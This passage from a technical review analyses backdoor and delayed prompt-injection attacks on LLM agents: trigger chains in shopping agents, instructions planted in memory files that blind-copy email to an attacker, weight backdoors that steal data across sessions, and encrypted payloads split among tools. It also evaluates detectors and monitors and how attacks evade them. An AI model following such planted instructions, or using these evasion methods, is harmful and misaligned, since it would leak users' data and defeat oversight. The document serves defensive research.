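| Operating system, action only | 85% | 73% | 81% (21%) | 38% (5%) |
| Database, thought and action | 98% | 96% | 92% (25%) | 7% (7%) |
| Database, action only | 98% | 97% | 91% (9%) | 16% (8%) |
| WebShop, thought and action | 91% | 95% | 90% (19%) | 22% (19%) |
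| WebShop, action only | 93% | 94% | 86% (21%) | 26% (17%) |

ReAgent did best in every row. Rephrasing failed because the trigger was part of what the user wanted, so a rephrased request for sneakers still contained it. For the same reason, the triggers didn't stand out as odd words, which are what the ONION filter removes. ONION ranked them about twenty-first on average among the most suspicious words in a request, but ranked a nonsense trigger from older research first.

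ReAgent's results varied with the model. In WebShop, it missed 10% of action-only attacks with GPT-3.5 and 48% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A stronger model also helped in the operating system, where ReAgent with GPT-4o missed only 12% of attacks, at a false-alarm rate of 6%.

The table also counts an attack as stopped if ReAgent detected it, even if the detection came too late. The planning check contributed most to catching backdoors that appear in both thought and action, but by the time it runs, a database agent may already have deleted the rows. The 7% in the third row is therefore good evidence that ReAgent can alert an operator after an attack, but weaker evidence that it can prevent the damage.

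### False alarms and cost

The false-alarm rate was 3% to 10% in the operating system and the database, and 12% to 24% in WebShop. At the WebShop average of 18%, a service that handled 1,000 honest orders a day would get about 180 false alarms. Many false alarms came from small differences in wording between the request and the reconstruction. For example, the request might have "below $40.00" and the reconstruction "within my price range", or one might have "looking for" and the other "need to purchase".

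In one comparison, asking the model to explain its judgement in writing reduced the false-alarm rate from 38% to 6% and the share of missed attacks from 14% to 10%. Standard measures of text similarity couldn't replace the model's judgement, because a malicious reconstruction may differ from the real request by only one word, such as "Adidas".

Li and colleagues describe ReAgent as lightweight. It needs no retraining, but they give no figures for running time or token use. Judging from the design, a run of $n$ steps needs $n+2$ extra calls to the language model, for $n$ execution checks, one reconstruction and one comparison. An agent that calls the model once per step would make 22 calls instead of 10 in a ten-step task, although the extra calls may be shorter.

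### Does the attacker face a dilemma?

Li and colleagues argue that the two checks put an attacker in a dilemma. Malicious behaviour that appears only in the action contradicts the thought, so the execution check finds it. If the behaviour also appears in the thought, the planning check finds it. When they ran the checks separately, each generally worked better on the kind of backdoor it was meant for.

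The separation was less clean in practice. In the published database example, the reconstructed request mentions deleting employees, although the deletion appears only in the agent's command, not in its thoughts. The instructions for the reconstruction also tell the model to use both thoughts and database commands, so the planning check probably had more information than the argument assumes. The extra information helps detection but makes the experiment a weaker test of the dilemma.

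The argument also depends on the malicious plan differing from the user's request, but an attacker can exploit the choices that many requests leave open. Suppose a user asks for a translation, and the agent writes that it will use Translate_v3 and then uses it. The action matches the thought, and a translation request can be inferred from the thoughts, so both checks pass. ReAgent's tests didn't include this Thought-Attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness when a user asks an agent to buy sneakers. Buying Adidas is consistent with the request, and the harm is that the agent never considered other brands fairly.

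ReAgent still caught most of the WebShop attacks, perhaps because the agents wrote the brand name into their thoughts or searches. An agent that searched normally and then described an Adidas pair as a good match would leave less for the planning check to find. The judgement is also hard in the paper's own shopping example, where ReAgent flags the word "Adidas" as suspicious. The user had asked for Stan Smith sneakers, which are an Adidas model, so an agent without a backdoor could have made the same search.

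An attacker might also accept a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer, and count on a consistency check to miss it. In *MirageBackdoor*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason correctly and then give a wrong answer. A consistency check by GPT-5 caught between 6% and 80% of these cases, depending on the question set.

Finally, ReAgent relies on the suspect model to judge itself. Li and colleagues assume that a backdoored agent keeps its general ability to analyse text, and their results support this for the backdoors they planted. But the model sees the user's request, including the trigger, during the planning check. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to train the model to approve its own behaviour whenever the trigger is present. A defender could use a different model for the check. PeerGuard, described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence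 (TrojAI) Final Report*, has several agents check whether each other's reasoning conflicts with their answers. This helps only if the agents don't share the same backdoor, and even a trustworthy judge would see no conflict between a request for sneakers and an Adidas purchase.

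## A web-shopping agent that needs several triggers in order

The shopping backdoors described so far need only one trigger, such as a request for sneakers. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built one that needs several in a fixed order. The first trigger is in the user's request, and the others are in the pages the agent visits while shopping. If an expected trigger is missing, the agent drops the attacker's plan and returns to the user's task. The attacker in this scenario is a company that trains a shopping agent and offers it to the public.

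### Three modes of behaviour

The backdoored policy has a normal mode, a malicious mode and a rollback mode, and the triggers seen so far decide which one applies:

$$a_t \sim \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{normal}} & \text{if no trigger has appeared}\\ \pi_{\text{malicious},k} & \text{if triggers } 1,\dots,k \text{ have appeared in order}\\ \pi_{\text{rollback}} & \text{if some trigger has appeared but the chain is broken.} \end{cases}$$

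In malicious mode, the agent takes the $k$-th action of the attacker's plan. No single observation contains the whole trigger, as with the game-playing policies that respond to a series of moves.

The experiments took place in WebShop, the simulated shop that Yang and colleagues also used, and the payload was to buy the most expensive item. Suppose a user asks for black-and-blue sneakers for wet weather, priced under $90, and the request also contains the rare string "tq". The run then has three steps:

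1. The agent searches for the expensive item instead of sneakers.
2. The results page lists that item, and text on the page acts as the second trigger. The agent clicks on the item.
3. The item's own page contains the third trigger, and the agent clicks "Buy".

The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the shop, because Qiu and colleagues explored it beforehand and chose triggers from text already on its pages. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) say in *WebShop* that the shop's search engine is deterministic, so the same wrong search always leads to the same page and the next trigger. In a real shop, where stock and rankings change, the chain of triggers would probably break more often.

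The string "tq" is also impractical because customers don't type it, so the attacker has to get it into the request. Qiu and colleagues therefore tried the ordinary word "exactly" instead, with the aim of making the agent buy one particular brand. This version worked every time at all three steps on the one model they tested it on.

### Why each step looks ordinary

A WebShop agent can only search or click, and every completed run ends with "Buy". An honest agent that finds the right product at once also searches, clicks and buys, so a detector that uses only the type of each action couldn't distinguish it from a backdoored agent. Checking the details of a single step doesn't help much either, because the agent searches for a real product, clicks one of the results and buys the item on the page. The actions are wrong only because they don't match the user's request for sneakers under $90.

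Every WebShop request includes a price limit, so a simple rule could stop this payload by blocking any purchase above the limit. The rule needs to check only the purchase step and the request. It would not stop the brand payload, or another version in which the agent buys items costing between $40 and $80, since a $60 item is within a $90 limit. A detector that compared the first search with the request could raise an alarm two steps before the purchase. Qiu and colleagues did not test any detectors, so nobody has measured how well either check would work on these agents.

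### Results at each step

The study covers five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. AgentLM and AgentEvol had already been trained on WebShop, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 are general-purpose models, and Qwen2.5-VL also reads images. The test set had 393 trajectories. Qiu and colleagues measured attack success at each step when all the triggers up to that point were present. They also broke the sequence of triggers in various ways and recorded how often the agent continued the attack (the false-trigger rate) and how often it rolled back (the correction rate).

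| Model | Attack success, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Highest false-trigger rate, step 3 | Lowest correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 95% |
| AgentEvol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 0% | 57% |
| Qwen3 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 99% | 100% | 75% | 4% | 26% |

At steps 1 and 2, the false-trigger rate was 0% for every model. The low correction rates for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-VL reflect cases where the agents carried out neither the payload nor the rollback, so the attack didn't go ahead.

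The paper's summary lists Qwen2.5-VL's success rate at step 3 as 100%, but its detailed results list 75%. Every figure in that summary row is identical to AgentLM's, so the row may have been copied by mistake.

Qiu and colleagues don't report how many complete runs ended in the wrong purchase. If failures at different steps are independent, about 92% of runs would end that way with Llama 3.1 (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95), and about 74% with Qwen2.5-VL.

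### Did the backdoor make the agents better?

Some of the backdoored agents were also better at ordinary shopping. Qiu and colleagues compared each original text model with a version trained on clean runs and a backdoored version. They tested all three in the normal shop, in a shop whose first response was blank, and in a shop that sometimes returned an unrelated page. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed by the original, clean-trained and backdoored agents, in that order.

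| Model | Normal shop | Blank first response | Unrelated pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM | 38 / 56 / 68% | 0 / 59 / 61% | 26 / 39 / 47% |
| AgentEvol | 80 / 78 / 80% | 0 / 55 / 78% | 58 / 55 / 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0 / 6 / 3% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 4 / 2% |
| Qwen3 | 1 / 18 / 10% | 1 / 22 / 10% | 1 / 8 / 7% |

AgentLM's improvement in the normal shop is too large to be just luck with the test tasks. Out of 200 tasks, the backdoored agent completed 28 that the clean-trained agent failed, and failed only 4 that the clean-trained agent completed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 50,000 comparisons. AgentEvol hardly improved in the normal shop but did much better after a blank response. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which had no earlier WebShop training, mostly did worse with the backdoor than with clean training alone.

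The gains in the test with unrelated pages are weak evidence of robustness, because many runs never received an unrelated page. In the runs that did, the backdoored AgentLM completed 1.8% of tasks and the backdoored AgentEvol 8.8%, while the original and clean-trained versions completed none. Nearly all of the backdoored AgentLM's advantage came from runs without an unrelated page.

These comparisons can't show whether the backdoor itself caused the gains. The clean-trained agents learned only from clean runs, while the backdoored agents also learned from runs that followed the attacker's plan and from broken chains in which the correct move was to go back. A fair test would need a third version, trained on the examples of going back but without a backdoor, and the study doesn't include one. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the training data, which they say reflects how unpredictable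 the environment is.

Other research, which did not involve backdoors, suggests that examples of recovery are enough. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, trained a desktop-application agent on runs that began with an agent's real mistake and ended with its repair. The share of tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on the same amount of text from successful runs raised it only to 13.8%. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), a small Llama 2 model also did better after training on examples of self-correction than after training on the full set of expert runs.

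The recovery examples are therefore the more likely cause, although the desktop agent was larger and had different tasks. Whatever the cause, a buyer who chose between the clean-trained and backdoored versions of AgentLM by their scores in the normal shop would pick the backdoored one.

### Does an ordered chain defeat testing?

Research on chatbots has argued that spreading triggers over a conversation makes a backdoor harder to find. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, point out that every change in the order or position of the triggers creates a new form of the attack. The numbers do grow quickly. With 1,000 candidate triggers and a chain of three, a tester who tries every sequence faces

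$$1{,}000^3 = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

possibilities. At one test per second, that would take about 32 years.

The shopping agent is much easier to test, because the string in the request is enough to cause the first wrong search. A tester can add each candidate to an ordinary request and check whether the agent's first search changes. Once a candidate changes the search, the tester keeps it and looks for the next trigger. For a chain of $k$ triggers and $N$ candidates, this takes at most $kN$ tests (here 3,000, or 50 minutes) instead of $N^k$. In WebShop, 1,000 tests would be enough, because the agent's wrong search opens the page with the second trigger, and the click that follows opens the page with the third.

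The near-zero false-trigger rates leave out the wrong search at step 1. The study treats "tq" as the complete trigger for that step, so it counts the search as a successful attack. A request that contains only "tq" can produce a false trigger only at steps 2 and 3, if the agent continues the attack without the triggers from the pages. A tester who watches the first step would still see the wrong search in 99% to 100% of cases.

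The tester still needs the right candidates, and a list of 1,000 may not include a rare string. The trigger may not even be a word. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026), the backdoor depends only on the number of the current turn in the conversation, and other backdoors depend on which tools the agent has available. Trying words would miss both kinds, although a long test conversation might reveal the first. The tester must also recognise the first wrong action, which is easy if the agent searches for an unrelated luxury product but harder if it searches for sneakers of a particular brand.

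### Chains that show nothing until they are complete

The billion sequences are an obstacle only if the model behaves normally until the last trigger appears. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to make a chatbot behave this way. They compare their design to a cryptographic method that splits a secret into pieces, so that anyone missing even one required piece learns nothing. Their chatbot was supposed to refuse a harmless request only after two triggers had appeared in separate messages.

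In practice, a single trigger often had some effect. In one version based on Llama 3, one of the two triggers alone caused a refusal in 59.8% of cases, compared with about 14% when there was no trigger. A version based on Mistral, another open model, used names as triggers. One name alone caused a refusal in 11% of cases, compared with 0.04% without a trigger. If a tester tried each candidate 30 times, the chance of seeing at least one refusal from that name would be

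$$1-(1-0.11)^{30} \approx 97\% .$$

For 1,000 candidates, this takes 30,000 tests. There are about 500,000 possible pairs, even ignoring order. Swapping the two triggers still activated the Mistral backdoors in 70% to nearly 100% of cases, so the order mattered less than one might expect.

Other versions came closer to the goal. In one, the first trigger alone never caused a refusal, and the second alone caused one in only 0.87% of cases. A tester would need about 340 tests per candidate to have a 95% chance of noticing the second trigger, or 340,000 tests in all, which is not much better than trying every pair.

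Hao and colleagues used conversation topics as triggers, and their backdoor worked in over 90% of cases on one model. Topics give a tester fewer combinations to try than words do, because a much shorter list can cover broad subjects. A list of 100 topics gives 10,000 ordered pairs.

Even when a backdoor shows no early signs, a tester doesn't need a separate test for every sequence. Software testers have the same problem with machines that fail only when certain events happen in a certain order. *Testing Event Sequences*, from the American standards agency NIST, explains that one long test covers many orderings because the events that matter don't have to be next to each other. With 100 events, 44 tests cover all 970,200 possible sequences of three different events.

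This shortcut may work less well on language models. When Tong and colleagues left one extra message between the two triggers, the Mistral backdoors activated in only 12% to 76% of cases, so a trigger might have no effect after dozens of other messages. If the agent has a rollback mode, a later trigger that appears too early in the long test might also make it treat the chain as broken and return to normal behaviour.

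## Instructions planted in an agent's memory or files and acted on later

Qiu and colleagues had to train their chain of triggers into the shopping agent's model. An attacker can get a similar delayed effect without changing the model, by writing something that the agent will read and save. Many agents keep notes between sessions, which are conversations that each start with an empty context. The notes are often plain text files, as in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source harness that works in a folder on the user's computer.

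*ZoneClaw* (2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to catch up on six unread emails and update its memory. Three of the emails contain harmless details, such as a travel-booking code. Another describes an IT procedure that requires the agent to send a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside "compliance" address, which belongs to the attacker. The attack then unfolds in three stages:

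1. The agent saves the procedure in its memory file, in the same form as the harmless details.
2. In a new session, the agent has to email a colleague called Sarah and follows the saved procedure.
3. It writes that it needs to copy the compliance address, and reports an email that also contains the three harmless details.

By the second session, nothing shows that the procedure came from a stranger, and the agent named the wrong file as the procedure's source. A filter on incoming mail could have caught the procedure in the first session, but a monitor that reads only the second session would just see the agent following its own notes.

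### How often planted text takes effect

Text can persist in a similar way within a single run, because the agent's plans, the memories it retrieves and the results of its tool calls all stay in the context for later steps. *BackdoorAgent*, a framework for testing attacks on agents, measures the effects of an attacker tampering with any of these three.

The researchers tested seven published attacks in four applications: answering questions, writing code, using websites and driving a car. The payloads were a wrong answer, a destructive command such as deleting a database, a wrong purchase and unsafe driving such as a sudden stop. Each attack tampered with only one part of the agent. For agents based on GPT models, the paper reports "trigger persistence" of 43.58% for attacks on planning, 77.97% for attacks on memory and 60.28% for attacks on tools.

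The name is misleading, because the detailed results list the same three numbers as average attack success rates. They measure how often the payload occurred, not how long the trigger stayed in the context. The averages cover two GPT models across three applications. They exclude the web, where the one GPT model tested almost never carried out the payload, and including it would lower the memory figure to about 68%. The memory figure applies when a fifth of the stored material is poisoned. The average was 53.06% with a tenth poisoned and 97.72% with half poisoned.

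The results behind these averages varied widely across individual models and applications. The table gives success rates for one attack on each part of the agent.

| Model | Application | BadChain (planning) | AgentPoison (memory) | AdvAgent (tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 1.0% | 86.5% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Web | 97.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Code | 41.7% | 76.5% | 85.4% |
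| Gemini 3 Flash | Web | 98.7% | 86.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Code | 61.1% | 98.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Web | 0% | 8.9% | 2.5% |

On coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was vulnerable to attacks through its memory and almost immune to attacks through its planning, while on web tasks the reverse was true. Memory was the weakest part on average for most model families, but an operator couldn't infer from that average which part of a particular agent to protect. An attack success rate of zero doesn't prove that a model is robust, since the planted text may not have reached it in a usable form.

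Task success was again a poor way to detect an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct code in 85.4% of the runs attacked with AgentPoison, compared with 75.8% of clean runs. More capable models weren't reliably safer. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the GPT models on clean runs in all three applications it attempted, but AgentPoison still succeeded in 74.9% of its coding runs and 90.4% of its driving runs.

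*BackdoorAgent* also tests a detector designed for models that give a single response. The detector looks for output tokens whose probabilities differ from a reference model's. In the agents, payload tokens had slightly higher probabilities than other tokens, but the difference was inconsistent between applications. The paper reports an AUROC only modestly above chance and calls the test preliminary. It suggests that ordinary reasoning, retrieved text and tool results dilute the signal. Planted text may also weaken the signal, as it weakens SpecGuard, because the reference model reads the same instruction.

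### ClawTrojan: rules hidden in a workspace

An attacker can also divide the planted text between several files, so that no single file contains the whole attack. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a project note that says release reports need a short diagnostic block. A configuration file that the agent reads later defines that block as text copied from `private_notes.txt`. When the user innocently asks for a release report, the agent may copy private text into a shared document.

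The ClawTrojan benchmark contains 339 attacks of this general kind in a simulated OpenClaw workspace. The attacks leak information, falsify documents, change the outcome of a task, or cause an effect elsewhere, such as sending a message. They include 919 steps in which planted text is meant to influence the agent. Without a defence, GPT-5.4 complied at 95.5% of these steps, and in 89.1% of the attacks it complied at every such step.

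Older tests had suggested that GPT-5.4 was almost immune to injected instructions. Tan and colleagues ran 949 cases from AgentDojo and 240 from InjecAgent against it, and none succeeded. In both benchmarks, the agent reads the injection and acts on it within one task.

The contrast probably exaggerates how much the delay itself helps an attacker. While building ClawTrojan, the researchers ran each attack on GPT-5.4 and repaired it if it failed to produce the expected result. They then ran it on GLM-5.1. They did not adapt the AgentDojo and InjecAgent attacks this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash played no part in this selection, so its result is a fairer estimate of how well the attacks transfer. The threat remains serious, since the model complied in 88.0% of steps and at every step in 74.3% of attacks.

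Each step also starts from a prepared copy of the workspace, so a later step may start with poisoned files even if the agent would have refused to write them earlier. The 89.1% is the share of attacks in which every step succeeded when tested this way, which isn't quite the same as the success rate of uninterrupted runs.

### DASGuard: tracing a rule to its writer

Tan and colleagues' defence, DASGuard, checks where instructions came from before they enter the agent's files. It sits in the harness and examines every file edit and tool call that the agent proposes. It applies an edit to a temporary copy first, then searches the changed passages for text that tries to control the agent, such as a standing rule or a change of policy. The suspicion score of a passage $s$ is

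$$D(s) = \max\{R(s),\,E(s),\,M(s)\},$$

where $R$ measures a match with fixed rules, $E$ a similarity in meaning to known examples, and $M$ a match with passages the defence has flagged before. It also joins nearby fragments that together form an instruction.

DASGuard then checks who wrote the passage, where it is going and whether the user authorised it. It treats text from the user or the system as trusted, but not text from a web page or tool result. If an untrusted rule is about to enter a file, the defence can delete it or turn it into a quotation, which keeps the information without giving the agent an instruction to follow. It blocks unauthorised external actions because some, such as sending an email, can't be undone. In the release-report example, it can intervene when the rule enters the configuration file and again when the agent is about to publish the private text.

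The table compares it with several other defences, all using GPT-5.4.

| Defence | Successful attack steps | Attacks successful at every step | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| ClawKeeper | 94.3% | 86.1% | 2.2% |
| MELON | 92.6% | 83.8% | 2.2% |
| PromptShield (8 billion parameters) | 88.7% | 77.9% | 3.3% |
| CaMeL | 74.3% | 52.5% | 5.4% |
| DASGuard | 15.8% | 5.9% | 13.0% |

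ClawKeeper, MELON and PromptShield mostly check the current text or the next action, and they made little difference. CaMeL, which restricts where data may flow, did better but still allowed 90.2% of the steps that leaked information.

DASGuard is a prefix detector, since earlier steps affect its judgement of the present one, but most of its success comes from labels that show who wrote each passage. Without these labels, 92.7% of attack steps succeeded, almost as many as with no defence. Removing the record of earlier findings raised the figure only from 15.8% to 20.1%.

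The 5.9% figure understates the remaining risk because it excludes any attack in which the defence stopped at least one step, even if another step still caused harm. Depending on the type of harm, between 11.1% and 29.0% of steps succeeded, and falsified documents were the hardest to prevent.

DASGuard disrupted 12 of the 92 clean steps, a sample so small that the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, even if the steps were independent. Tan and colleagues propose sending doubtful cases to the user, which may be tolerable for an occasional change to a policy file. But an agent that edits hundreds of files a day could produce more requests than anyone would read carefully.

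DASGuard also needs a harness that records where text came from and lets the defence inspect each write, so it would be hard to use with a commercial agent that hides its memory. The evaluation did not include attackers who know about the defence and imitate the user's own conventions.

### Which of these are backdoors?

The email procedure in *ZoneClaw* is a delayed prompt injection, not a backdoor in the strict sense, because nobody tampered with the model. It also has no special trigger, since it applies to every outgoing email. The ClawTrojan attacks are delayed prompt injections too, but some are more like backdoors. For example, a rule about release reports has no effect until somebody asks for one.

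The memory attacks in *BackdoorAgent* use explicit triggers, so they fit the broader definition of a backdoor as hidden conditional behaviour. The condition is in the agent's stored material, whereas BadAgent, in its original form, is a backdoor in the model's weights.

A backdoor in the weights can also use memory. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, trained models to carry out an attack over several sessions after a random five-character string appears once. In their main scenario, the agent never has access to both files and the network in the same session. It therefore records in memory that the attack has begun, collects private data when it can read files, and sends the data out when it next has network access. It continues to do the user's work between these steps.

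Four models completed the whole sequence without a mistake in 71.7% to 94.7% of triggered tests on average. Two models also completed it 85% of the time in OpenClaw. Without the trigger, the agents took some step of the attack in 0% to 7.3% of tests, but attempted the final transfer in at most 0.7%.

Here the memory stores the attack's progress and the stolen data, but the model's weights determine the next step, so deleting the memory entry only interrupts the attack. Scanning the memory for written instructions may find nothing, though scanning it for private data might still expose the attack. Dai and colleagues did not report such a test.

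### Recalling a memory before sending an email

If a planted rule contains the attacker's address, the agent has to look up the address before it can send anything there. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tests a detector that raises an alarm if the agent recalls a stored fact and then sends an email in the same session. The detector reads only the names and times of tool calls, not their contents.

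The main dataset has 2,520 runs by nine open-weight models. In every run, the attacker had planted a rule in a document, and the test was whether the agent later sent an email to an outside address. The detector flagged 1,879 of the 1,919 successful attacks and 40 of the 601 failed ones. Because it gives only a yes or a no, its AUROC is the average of the detection rate and the share of failed attacks it correctly left alone:

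$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{1{,}879}{1{,}919}+\frac{561}{601}\right) \approx 0.956 .$$

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.9904 using 19 features of each session, such as the number of recalls and which tool came first. But the 2,520 sessions contained only 22 different combinations of those features, and a table that stored the usual outcome for each combination did equally well. On combinations the classifier had never encountered, its accuracy fell to 76.2%, the same accuracy it would get by calling every session an attack. The higher AUROC therefore doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a new kind of session.

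Neither AUROC measures how often the detector flags harmless sessions, because every session in the comparison contained planted text. An assistant that looks up a customer's preferences and then writes to the customer produces the same sequence of calls as an attack. In separate tests with 13 models, the false-alarm rate on harmless tasks was between 24.7% and 57.6%. If 100 of 10,000 sessions were attacks, then even at the lowest of these rates the detector would catch about 98 of them and raise about 2,445 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real.

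An earlier version of the paper recommended the rule as a first filter, followed by a check on the recipient. The current version withdraws that advice. The recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside addresses, so it couldn't separate them from the attacks.

The method also depends on how the harness delivers memories. When the agent could get the planted information only through a logged recall, the recall came first in all 289 successful attacks examined. Many harnesses instead insert memories into the context automatically, which leaves no recall to log. In one such test, 28 of 40 successful attacks contained no recall before the email. In the other 12, the agent had looked up unrelated facts, so the method flagged those attacks only by coincidence.

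Logging what the agent writes to memory helps in some of these cases. In 24 of the 28 missed attacks, the agent saved something before it sent the email. But an alarm for that sequence also went off in 22 of 33 harmless sessions. When the harness handled both saving and recall without logged calls, neither sequence appeared in any of 53 successful attacks. Dai and colleagues' agents also receive memories automatically, so a detector that relies on logged recalls would probably miss that backdoor too.

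### Following data from a stranger's text to a sensitive action

A log of tool names can show that an agent recalled something from memory before sending an email, but not that the email used what was recalled. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) presents CausalTrace, which is meant to establish that connection by turning a run into a graph with three kinds of link: one step used another's data, passed on its trust, or made it possible.

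In their example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The page contains hidden instructions to create a deploy token, a credential that gives access to the project, and send it to an outside address. The agent reads the issue, opens the settings, creates the token and sends it. Developers create tokens and make web requests every day, but the user's request calls for neither. In the graph, a path leads from the hidden instructions to the outside address.

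The system then asks whether the harm would have happened if someone had blocked the hidden text. In the notation of causal inference, with $I$ for the injection and $Y$ for the harmful outcome, it has to estimate

$$P\big(Y=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(I=0)\big).$$

The "do" means that an outsider removes the injection and leaves everything else unchanged. If the probability of harm would then be close to zero, the injection was necessary for it. This test should not flag an assistant that recalls a customer's address and emails the customer at the user's request, because the request led to the email.

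*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* reports strong detection, better than methods that look for suspicious wording, but its abstract gives no false-alarm rate. *DriftNet* (2026) presents a different detector, a small neural network that also reads whole runs. It flagged none of 218 runs in which an agent had resisted an injection, and 2.9% of the harmless runs chosen as difficult cases. DriftNet needs a completed run, so it can't prevent the harm in that run.

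CausalTrace needs a more detailed record than the recall rule does. If the harness logs only tool names, or inserts a memory without recording it, the record will lack part of the path. CausalTrace could also mistake legitimate work for an attack when a user lets a document decide what the agent does. For example, a user who asks an agent to follow the installation guide in a downloaded project wants outside text to determine the agent's actions. Removing the guide would prevent those actions, just as removing an injection would prevent the actions it caused. The system could also miss a backdoor in the model's weights, because the trigger need not contain an instruction to trace.

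An agent may act on a planted memory in a later session than the one in which it was planted. If the graph covers only the session in which the agent sends the email, the path starts at the agent's own memory and may look trustworthy. *AgentTracer* (2026) searches older logs for the tool call that created or changed the memory, then joins the graphs of the two sessions. In an exploratory test on 45 cross-session attacks, it identified where the injection had entered in more than 85% of them. It works best when agents write down their reasoning before each tool call, and is less accurate when only the calls are available.

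## A payload divided among the tools of several agents

The ClawTrojan attacks divide an instruction between files, but anyone who opens the files can read each part. An attacker can also encrypt a payload, split it into fragments and deliver them through tools that belong to different agents. No agent holds the whole payload or can read its own fragment, and all of the agents can behave benignly throughout.

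Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Shadows*, introduced this attack for teams in which a manager agent divides a request among several sub-agents and combines their results. It has three stages:

1. Some of the sub-agents' tools return the correct result with an encrypted fragment added to it.
2. The fragments collect in the sub-agents' memories while the team works.
3. After the team has finished, a program outside the agents gathers the fragments, decrypts and joins them, and runs the result.

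The backdoor is in the tools, and the trigger is a task that leads the agents to use every tool that carries a fragment of the payload. On the two main benchmarks, the attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts with five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Task accuracy never fell by more than five percentage points. With an ordinary request, the tampered tools almost never completed a payload. On a harder set of tasks, success fell to between 51% and 77% because the agents often failed to follow the instructions leading to the right tool.

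Zhu and colleagues left defences to later work. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack to measure how early a detector can flag it. They also compared a detector that reads the run so far with one that reads only the latest observation, which few studies of agent backdoors do directly.

### The recorded runs

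In this scenario, the attacker writes the task and controls both the program that joins the fragments and some of the tools. The attacker can't change the agents, their models or the monitor. The monitor receives every agent's thoughts, actions and observations in one stream, but doesn't see the joining program.

The researchers used two sets of tools. In one, three sub-agents query a database of employees, projects and salaries. In the other, they call online services for weather, news and geography. Each attack splits its payload into four fragments, one in each of four tools, and the payload works only if all four arrive. Five open-weight models with 3 to 35 billion parameters produced 2,082 runs, averaging 14 steps each.

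| What happened in the run | Runs | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|
| No fragment arrived | 1,101 | Safe |
| Fragments arrived, but the payload failed to assemble or execute | 553 | Safe |
| The payload assembled and executed | 428 | Unsafe |

The attack succeeded in 43.6% of the runs with payload fragments. The rate ranged from 14.5% with one Qwen2.5 model to 72.1% with a Gemma 4 model. The tools affected the success rate as much as the model did. With a small Qwen3 model, the attack succeeded 84% of the time for the online services and 19% for the database.

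The false-alarm rates may include detections of real tampering. If a detector flags a fragment in one of the 553 runs in the middle row of the table, the study counts the alarm as false.

### One observation or the run so far

The prefix detector computes statistics about the text of all the steps so far. Two of the most useful are the entropy of the characters and the share that belong to base64, an alphabet for writing encrypted data as text. Gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, turns the statistics into a probability that the run is unsafe. The competing per-output detector uses a few of the same statistics, but only for the current observation.

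To compare the two detectors fairly, Fernandez Arias and colleagues allowed each a false-alarm rate of 1% on runs without fragments. On runs not used to set the thresholds, the actual rates were 1.0% to 1.7%. They tested each detector with and without observation length as one of its statistics. The table gives the share of the 428 successful attacks that each version caught.

| Detector | Uses length? | Encrypted fragments | Fragments disguised as words |
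|---|---|---|---|
| Run so far | Yes | 99.3% | 65.2% |
| Run so far | No | 99.5% | 44.4% |
| One observation | Yes | 100% | 77.8% |
| One observation | No | 93.7% | 30.4% |

Encrypted fragments are easy to notice because they appear as long strings of random characters after an ordinary table or weather report. A single observation is enough to spot one, and both detectors typically flagged the attack within the first two steps.

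For the last column, the researchers replaced each encrypted fragment in the recorded runs with a sequence of ordinary English words that encodes the same piece of the payload. They didn't run the agents again, so the test can't show whether agents would behave the same way after reading such text. Observations containing the disguised fragments were still about a third longer than clean ones, which helps explain why the per-output detector did better than the prefix detector when both could use length.

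Without length, the prefix detector performed better overall, but not in every case. It was ahead with all five models in the database environment and behind with four of the five in the online-services environment. A real defender would have no reason to ignore length, so the lower figures roughly indicate how well detection would work against an attacker who kept observations at their normal length. No attack in this experiment did so.

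### When it helps to combine steps

A simple calculation shows why either detector can win. Suppose a detector gives each step a suspicion score, and the scores in harmless runs are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An attack raises the mean score of step $i$ by $\delta_i$. For a single step, and for the sum of $n$ steps, the AUROC is

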